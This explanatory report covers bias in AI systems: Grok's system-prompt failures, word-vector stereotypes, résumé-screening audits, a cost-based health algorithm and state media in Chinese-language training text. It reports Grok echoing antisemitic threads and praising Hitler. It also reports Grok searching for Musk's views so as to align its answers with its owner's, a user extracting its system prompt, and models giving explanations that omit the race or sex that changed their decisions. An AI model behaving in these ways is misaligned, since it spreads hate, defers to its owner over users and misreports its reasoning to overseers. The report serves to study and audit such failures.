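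xAI searched for the harmful lines by ablation, removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour stopped. It blamed three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another required Grok to work out the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third required humanlike replies that kept the conversation engaging.

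None of these lines mentions Jews or Hitler, but they made a hateful reply more likely when a user tagged Grok under an antisemitic post. The model's input then contained both the post and the instruction to match its tone, while the instructions to be engaging and unafraid of offence weakened the model's tendency to refuse. Grok's hateful reply became part of the thread, so the input contained one more hateful post to match when the next user tagged the bot. xAI described this effect in its statement, which said that the lines reinforced leanings that users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

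In the best-known thread, an account named Cindy Steinberg had called children killed in Texas floods "future fascists". Grok's replies drew attention to the Jewish surname. When a user asked which historical figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. NPR reports that in other threads, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI's employees had written a rule that let users supply this prejudice, though they had not written any of it into the prompt themselves.

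Matching a user's tone is harmless in most conversations. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of Grok's exchanges on X, includes one in which a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok. Grok swore back and correctly explained what heat does to muscle proteins. Someone testing the July instructions on ordinary posts might have seen nothing worse.

xAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. It fits the timing, and Grok 4, the model that xAI released on 9 July, ran with the published line about politically incorrect claims without any report of a similar episode. Echoing doesn't explain everything, though, since Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting from users. xAI also put the blame on the prompt and not on the model underneath. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that a tweak to the system prompt can't push other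 companies' models into Nazism, a remark that Simon Willison collected in *13 posts tagged "xai"*. If Bicking is right, the deeper fault was in Grok's training. Ablations can show that the behaviour stops without certain lines, but they can't show that those lines would have had the same effect on a better-trained model. Musk's own explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", also points to the model.

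xAI's repaired prompt kept the permission for politically incorrect claims and now required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. It also let Grok ignore a user who demanded a partisan answer in a fixed format. The politics of the answers kept swinging. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* notes that in the Times analysis, the first update after the scandal moved them sharply to the left, and that xAI undid this within days.

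### Looking up the owner's opinion

Grok 4 soon showed a political bias that no published instruction called for. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning showed it searching X for Musk's posts on the subject and noting that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". Other users got similar results on abortion and immigration. In one of their screenshots, Grok's reasoning includes the words "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered", as Engadget reports in *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*.

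Willison got Grok to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk's opinions, and the prompt required sources representing all parties on contested questions. The prompt also identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. Willison's best guess was that, because Grok had learned that Musk owns xAI, it searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. A test with different wording supports this. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok searched more widely and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments. Grok didn't always search for Musk's opinion, even when asked for its own. Another user saw it look up its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

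On 15 July xAI confirmed most of this guess. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. If so, a line that only stated the product's name and maker had biased the model's answers on a war, and a reviewer looking for political instructions would have missed that line.

When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had also searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's failure and answered "MechaHitler", which the previous model had called itself on 8 July.

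xAI dealt with both problems by adding more instructions. Answers now had to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate line, which Willison (2025) quotes, ruled out web searches about Grok's own identity or preferences. An instruction like this suppresses a learned habit without removing it from the weights. xAI seems to have understood that, since a comment in the prompt's code promised that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

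Other developers also patch their models this way. In April 2026, the published instructions for OpenAI's coding assistant banned it from mentioning goblins, trolls, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Willison quotes the ban in *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*.

### Publishing prompts

Publishing instructions would let outsiders catch a biased one, as Collier did at St George's, but only if the published text is the one in use. In July 2025, xAI's published prompts did not match the ones Grok was using. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and found that it had never been there, so anyone who relied on the repository during those 16 hours was reading the wrong instructions. Willison noted that xAI copied prompts to GitHub by hand and urged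 the company to automate the updates.

The published prompts don't appear to have been kept up to date in 2026 either. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an undated page that tracks the repository, lists the repository as one year old. The page is probably from 2026, since xAI only promised to publish its prompts in May 2025. It lists the latest change as six months old and the maintainers as inactive. xAI had changed its prompts several times in July 2025 alone, so six months without a change seems unlikely, though possible. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major laboratory publishing the prompts of its chat products, which suggests that he no longer counted xAI. In July 2026 xAI released the code of Grok Build, a programming tool separate from the chatbot. The release included the main system prompt but no history of earlier versions.

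The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) compared eight developers and found that only Anthropic and xAI released the system prompts of their leading models, while others, including Google and OpenAI, did not. Anthropic's published text omits the descriptions of the tools that Claude, its chatbot, can use, but readers can see how the company instructs Claude on a dispute in which the company has a stake. In June 2026 American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for some weeks. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the dates and asks for a fair, accurate account without personal opinions.

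Grok's website once accidentally exposed the prompts for several of its personas. One persona was explicitly meant to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*.

Even a complete and current prompt shows only part of what steers a model's answers. After xAI withdrew the February instruction that protected Musk and Trump, Grok still softened its criticism of them in tests in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other hidden control. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for those controls to be published too.

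### Reviewing changes and testing them

Requiring a second person to approve each change would probably have stopped the February and May edits, if xAI's account of them is true. It might not have stopped the 7 July change, because an update to other code brought those instructions back, and a reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt would not have seen it. Round-the-clock monitoring didn't prevent the damage either. xAI states that it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the bot stayed online into the afternoon. Review by colleagues also doesn't protect against a slant that the company wants. The 6 July instructions were official, and xAI had published them.

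Testing before release is the more promising safeguard, because it examines the chatbot's answers. *Who Controls the Conversation?* argues that developers, users and models may understand a word like "neutral" differently, so an auditor has to check a prompt's effects as well as its wording. The simplest test is to give the chatbot the same inputs under the old and new prompts and compare the answers. A dozen questions about baseball and dogs would have exposed the May edit within minutes. Outsiders can run such comparisons too, as the Times did.

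What a test finds depends heavily on its inputs. The 41 survey questions were well suited to finding a political shift, but they would probably have missed the July failure, which mostly needed a hostile thread to trigger it. To find that failure, a tester would have had to write hostile threads, or take real ones from X, and run them through the complete system with every instruction that the code adds. For Gemini, a tester would have needed a list of historical requests.

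*Don't Change My View* (2025), which tests a method for detecting ideological shifts from outside, uses Grok 4's original system prompt as its neutral baseline, although that prompt already contained the line about politically incorrect claims. Such an audit can detect that a developer has changed a chatbot's politics, but not whether the chatbot was balanced before the change. The developer also still decides how to respond to the result. A test of the 6 July prompt would have shown xAI that Grok's answers on the economy were moving to the right. But the company would have had little reason to hold the update back, since Musk had publicly promised to change the chatbot's politics.

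## Prejudice learned from text, hiring records and health-care spending

Systems that learn from ordinary text, hiring records or medical bills can acquire prejudice that no designer wrote into them, as image generators did from captioned pictures. Researchers have to measure this prejudice because they can't find it by reading a formula or a prompt. Deleting the obvious source often leaves much of the bias in place.

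### Stereotypes in word vectors

An early measurement of prejudice learned from text used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words by the other words found near them. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, tested GloVe, a ready-made set of word vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text. GloVe gives each word 300 numbers, derived from counts of its neighbours within a ten-word window, so words that appear in similar surroundings get similar lists.

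Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products. The length of a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose each list had only two numbers: how often a word occurs near "her" and how often it occurs near "his". Let "nurse" be (8, 2), "engineer" (2, 8), "woman" (9, 1) and "man" (1, 9). The similarity of "nurse" to "woman" is 0.99, and its similarity to "man" is 0.35. Two words get a high similarity when people use them near the same words, so "nurse" can be close to "woman" even if no sentence in the text states that nurses are women.

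The test subtracts one similarity from the other. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A and B, it computes:

s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

With "woman" as A and "man" as B, "nurse" gets 0.64 and "engineer" −0.64. The full test compares two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

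By convention, a d of 0.8 is large. Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how much faster people pair some concepts than others. They reproduced every human bias they tried, including these:

| Association | d in word vectors | d in people |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.41 | 1.17 |
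| Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 | 0.72 |
| Maths with male words, arts with female ones | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| Young people's names with pleasant words, old people's with unpleasant ones | 1.21 | 1.42 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the "subjects" in the first are words, but the direction is the same in every row. The race result also held for names from a field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They found that white-sounding names got 50 per cent more invitations to interview.

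The vectors reflected facts as well as prejudices, because the counting procedure that produced them doesn't distinguish between the two. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job title's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of American workers in that job who were women.

Pretraining rewards a language model for learning the same associations. If "she" follows "The nurse said that" more often than "he" does in the training text, the model will predict the next word more accurately by favouring "she". Caliskan and colleagues concluded that any system that learns language well enough to use it will also acquire the historical associations in it. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied their test to newer models and reports gender effect sizes (d) between 1.01 and 1.45.

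An association in the vectors does not necessarily bias decisions about people. A model might link women with the arts and still score a female and a male engineer equally.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon began building programs to pick the best job candidates from their résumés. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on accounts from five anonymous sources who knew the project. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

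By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings of applicants for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

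The mostly male data can't fully explain the penalty, though people often cite it as the cause. If the label was "hired", and Amazon had hired women as readily as men with similar résumés, the fitted weight on "women's" would be near zero. A penalty would arise only if past decisions had been harder on women, or if the design rewarded resemblance to the typical past applicant. Dastin doesn't report which label the team used.

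Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending terms. But each model recognised some 50,000 terms, and the company had no guarantee that the models wouldn't sort candidates by sex in other ways. At St George's, by contrast, the penalty for being a woman was a single number. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

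### What remains after deleting the group

Deleting a feature from the data may not be enough to remove a bias. Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, are equally large and equally good. Past selectors gave every applicant a fair mark, then took 3 points off anyone from group B. An employer fits a formula to these marks after deleting the column that records group. The file still shows who lives in certain postcodes, which are home to 80 per cent of group B and 20 per cent of group A.

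In those postcodes, 80 per cent of applicants belong to B, so the selectors deducted an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. Elsewhere, 20 per cent belong to B, and the average deduction was 0.6 points. The formula that best reproduces the marks therefore gives the postcodes a weight of 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8. Since 80 per cent of B come from those postcodes and lose 1.8 points, B loses an average of 1.44 points. A loses an average of 0.36, so the formula puts B about 1.1 points behind A, even though the two groups are equally good.

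Deleting the column removes almost two-thirds of the original gap, but it also moves part of the penalty onto members of A who live in the marked area. The gap grows again as the remaining data identifies the group more accurately. If the marker covers a share p of B and 1 − p of A, the gap is 3(2p − 1)² points. When p is 95 per cent instead of 80, the gap is 2.4 points.

Language models can infer ethnicity and gender from résumés without names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral résumés for real Singapore job advertisements, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men and women from four ethnic groups. Language models identified ethnicity with F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, between 0.925 and 0.997, and gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. When they removed the clues one type at a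 time, one model's score for ethnicity fell from 0.972 to 0.130, and nearly all of the drop came when they removed the languages.

Deleting the languages line may not hide an applicant's background. Tan and colleagues removed languages last, after the other clues, so their test couldn't show how much those clues reveal on their own. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave 620 Australian résumés an identical languages line and varied only the sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 76 per cent of the time on average. They always did so when the cues were explicit, but the rate for the faintest cues ranged from 9 to 69 per cent depending on the model. An employer could cut those sentences too, but would lose any evidence they give of the applicant's ability. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps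 in salary expectations* points out that men and women tend to write differently, so the remaining prose may also reveal gender.

### Audits of language models as recruiters

Instead of training its own model, an employer can now ask a general language model to read résumés. The model hasn't learned from that employer's past decisions, so any bias comes from its pretraining, its post-training or the prompt. Auditors usually test for bias by giving the model two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name.

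Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, giving each 24,024 pairs of résumés written for real American job postings. The models answered yes or no to whether an applicant should get a phone interview. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered yes for applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than for those with Black-sounding names. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points, although two of those results would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested on sex favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points.

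Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected for the prejudice in the pretraining text and has since moved towards neutrality. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on either measure. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

An earlier audit of GPT-3.5 had found the opposite bias, in favour of women. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked it to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés out of 100. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, white women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely to get the job than similar white men, Black women 1.7 points more likely, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. Averaging across both sexes would have hidden most of the penalty on Black men, because the model favoured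 Black women. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes another contradiction, between two audits of the same version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the models were asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models for a salary estimate instead of a yes or no. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 1.0 and 2.8 per cent. So a model that selects more women for interview might still suggest paying them less than men.

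The salary gap reflects both gender and word choice, because the male versions used words like "decisive" where the female ones used "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it played a senior expert. Where the effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the adjectives explained the rest. Whether the adjectives' share counts as bias depends on whether "decisive" is evidence of ability or just a word people tend to use for men.

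Adding realistic hiring details to a prompt can also change how much a model discriminates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed that simple prompts telling models not to discriminate nearly eliminated the gaps between groups of candidates. They then added material an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. In one model, Mistral Small, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, even with the warnings against bias still in place. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was contributing to the gaps, but removing it made little difference.

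An audit can also find bias that isn't there. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between equally qualified candidates, the selection-rate ratio relative to Anglo candidates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. But the models were mostly choosing whichever résumé came first. Once Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie at least 94 per cent of the time, and the apparent discrimination vanished. When the models scored résumés separately, any common difference between ethnic groups was below 0.13 points out of 100.

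This doesn't refute the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties and reversed the order of each pair, and across 18 models they still found an advantage for résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. The two audits covered different groups, jobs and models, so both may be right. Together, they show that many models react to a candidate's identity when they shouldn't, usually by a few percentage points, but they don't support a general claim that language models discriminate for or against women or minorities in hiring. Even small differences matter when one model screens applicants for thousands of employers. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, to face class-action claims of discrimination.

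### Predicting cost instead of illness

In hiring, other features can still reveal an applicant's group after that field is deleted from the data. In American health care, researchers found a large racial bias that came from the label the algorithm was trained to predict, which was health-care spending.

Hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose which patients get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one widely used tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital, along with their medical records and costs. The tool did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that patients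 with higher costs are sicker.

The tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in doctors and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. A tool that predicts cost accurately will therefore give Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. The hospital automatically enrolled patients whose scores were in the top 3 per cent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

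To show the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection, replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The much-quoted 46.5 per cent figure depends on data about patients' actual health, which a hospital wouldn't have in advance.

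Their second experiment is a better guide to what a developer could achieve. They trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. These are the results for the patients with the highest 3 per cent of scores:

| Label | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
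| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. An insurer that mainly wants to save money might prefer to predict cost, but cost is the wrong thing to predict for a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients.

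The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Doctors, who had the final say on most enrolments, had corrected far less of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen patients at random from each band of scores.

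Changing the label worked because the researchers had a better one. The new label, diagnosed illness, may still understate how sick some Black patients are, because patients who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. Employers have a harder time finding a better label, since the obvious replacement for past hiring decisions is supervisors' ratings, and supervisors can be prejudiced too.

### Removing stereotypes from inside a model

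Another approach leaves the data and the label alone and edits what the model has learned. For word vectors, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, proposed finding the direction that separates words like "he" from words like "she", then removing it from every word that shouldn't have a gender:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Here g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. In the two-number example, this turns both "nurse" and "engineer" into (5, 5), so neither is closer to "woman" than to "man". Words such as "mother" keep their gender.

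Real vectors have hundreds of other directions, and much of the stereotype remains in them. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations before the treatment and used a program to sort their treated vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before treatment. A classifier trained on 1,000 treated words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 89 per cent accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that learned from biased hiring records could use those nearby words much as the formula in the example used postcodes.

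Karvonen and Marks tried a related edit on four open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. While a model reads a résumé, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They found the directions along which these activations differed between Black and white candidates and between men and women, then moved every candidate's activations to the midpoint along each direction. The gaps that had remained after the written warnings fell below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

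Gonen and Goldberg's objection may still apply, since information about race could remain in other directions. But applicants are affected by the model's decisions, and the evidence on those is encouraging. The larger obstacle is that an employer renting a closed commercial model can't edit its activations. Changing the training text is even less practical for a customer. In Kellogg Insight, the researcher Tessa Charlesworth doubts that even developers will retrain on different text, since they have little incentive to start again and there is little evidence that it is the most effective remedy.

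Asking a model to explain its decisions is a poor way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a rationale could widen the gaps between groups.

### What repeated audits can catch

That leaves employers with testing, and one test isn't enough. The result for Mistral Small changed when Karvonen and Marks added a few paragraphs about a company. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* reports that assertive, stereotypically masculine language in job advertisements lowered the scores of female candidates. An employer would therefore have to test the model with its own prompts and advertisements, and repeat the test whenever it changed either of them or the supplier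 updated the model. It would also need a version of each résumé without a name. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models marked résumés down for having any gendered name, male or female, while others marked them up, which a comparison of men with women would miss.

Even a careful audit of matched résumés can't detect a penalty for career breaks that falls mainly on mothers, because both copies contain the same career. *PopResume* (2026) tries to address this problem with résumés built from American population statistics, in which education and work experience differ between groups as they do in reality. It then separates the part of a score difference that comes through qualifications from the part that comes through stand-ins for group membership, such as names and addresses. Someone still has to decide whether a career break counts as a qualification or a stand-in.

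## Government-controlled media in training text

The stereotypes in word vectors came from millions of people writing independently. Political text is often less spontaneous because some governments tell newspapers what to print and delete text they dislike. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced such text from Chinese newspapers to the answers of American chatbots. They needed six studies because outsiders can't see what OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on.

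### Scripted news on the open web

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One held 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both with CulturaX, an open training set of web pages that includes nearly 190 million Chinese documents.

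Waight and colleagues compared documents using cosine similarity, as the tests on word vectors did, but here each document's list counted sequences of five words. Two reporters who cover the same flood will use many of the same words, but they will rarely write the same five in a row unless one copied the other or both copied a third text. The researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above that threshold, and each judged that at least 85 per cent involved copying.

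About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Pages about football or the weather matched at about that rate. Pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates between 3.3 and 24 per cent, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. In UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, co-author Brandon Stewart explains that the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like general information.

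*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, reports that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a training set than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares pages that share passages with state media with pages hosted by Wikipedia. When the team counted shared passages for both, state media was still 12 times more common.

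### Phrases that commercial models remember

A company could have filtered this text out before training, so the team next checked whether commercial models had been trained on it. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages, gave each model the first half of each phrase, and checked how closely its continuation matched the real second half. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, and their rates were at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The team estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, which makes it less likely that the models completed them only because the wording was formulaic.

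The models' training data therefore probably included these phrases, perhaps in foreign newspapers that quoted them. Neither the web count nor the memory test shows that the text changed any model's opinions.

### Training a model on scripted articles

To test for that, the researchers changed what a model learned, which they did in only one of the six studies. They used Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

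- scripted news articles;
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, similar in topic, year and length;
- random CulturaX pages that did not match state-coordinated media.

Each version then received the same English training in following instructions. For each of 144 prompts about China, GPT-4o compared that version's answer with the original model's and picked the one more favourable to the Chinese government.

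After extra training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if the extra text had made no difference. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country that "fully reflects people's democracy". The version trained on the same number of unscripted articles described it as a hybrid system, and the version trained on random web pages still described it as autocratic.

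This is good evidence that scripted news can cause a slant, because the three versions differed only in the documents they were trained on. The random pages also moved answers somewhat towards the government, so part of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general. The size of the effect in a commercial model is much less certain. The 80 per cent figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, so a slight change in tone counts as much as a reversal. Llama was also trained on the articles last, and recent training tends to influence models more. In a commercial model's training data, scripted news is scattered among trillions of other words.

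### One question in two languages

The slant in Llama was strongest when the researchers asked it questions in Chinese. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they too should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English.

Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in English and Chinese and translated the answers, so that nine assistants could compare each pair without knowing the original languages. The assistants rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, no different from guessing. With a language model as judge, the figures for China were 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports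 that ChatGPT, asked in English whether China is a democracy, answered that it isn't generally considered one. Asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on how you define "democracy".

The team then repeated the test with 822 real questions about Xi or the Communist Party from ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same slant. In a sample of Chinese users' political requests to ChatGPT, half were for text to use in school essays or at work, so the slant may reach readers who don't know a chatbot was involved.

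In both experiments, the researchers varied the language of the question but not the training data, so the results show that language changes the answer without showing why. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese text with no state involvement might be more pro-China anyway. A model might also adjust its answer to the kind of person likely to be asking in that language. In Chinese, several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, with no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This favours the state media explanation, because Chinese state media might produce warmth towards North Korea and national pride wouldn't. But the opinions of ordinary people who had read those media for years might produce it too.

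### From China to 37 countries

The last study looked for the same pattern in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, so that one government's media could dominate the text in that language. Vietnam qualifies, but no Spanish-speaking country does. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the answers in its own language were, compared with answers in English. In the countries with the most press freedom, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

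The team tested whether models give more favorable answers about everything in some languages. They asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. The result is still a correlation, because countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways, including how much text their people put online. A model with little text to draw on might repeat official descriptions even if nobody had censored the alternatives.

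Waight and colleagues write that no single piece of evidence "is decisive on its own" but argue that state media control is the explanation that best fits all six studies. That seems right for China, where they found state media text in training data and showed that it can shift a model's answers. The case is weaker for Vietnam and Turkmenistan, where they did neither.

Companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time it came out, so the team repeated the memory, language and cross-country tests on current ones. The co-author Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and pro-government tilt. This means that the tilt was generally stronger where the press was less free, and that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 79 per cent of the variation between countries. Every current model was still more favourable to China's leaders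 and institutions in Chinese than in English. The new models also completed far more of the state-media phrases, but this may only reflect better memory, since they completed more of the ordinary phrases too. The repeated tests show that the findings were not a quirk of old models, but they add no evidence about the cause, because the team did not repeat the training experiment on a current model.

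This can happen without anyone planning it. Another co-author, Margaret Roberts, told UC San Diego that the findings are not evidence that AI companies wanted to please these governments or that the governments had chatbots in mind. Now that the effect is public, governments have a reason to plant text for models to learn from.

### China's written rules for chatbots

The Chinese government also regulates chatbots directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. Article 4 requires these services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbids them to incite subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system.

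The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, attaches numerical limits to these phrases. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power and "harming the national image". Developers must reject any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The recommended test methods include a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly.

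The standard also calls for two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model has to refuse the questions in one bank and should answer those in the other, which must cover China's political system, image, history and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore can't comply by having the chatbot refuse every question about China. The chatbot has to answer without harming the national image, and the safest way to do that is to repeat the official position.

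DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, helped draft the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated it, notes that fierce competition among Chinese AI companies makes it unclear how far the stricter parts can be enforced. Where companies comply, the rules can bias a model in both ways. A keyword filter is an explicit rule, and the 5 per cent limit changes what the model can learn, as the filter on C4 did for African-American English.

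### Refusals and slant in Chinese models

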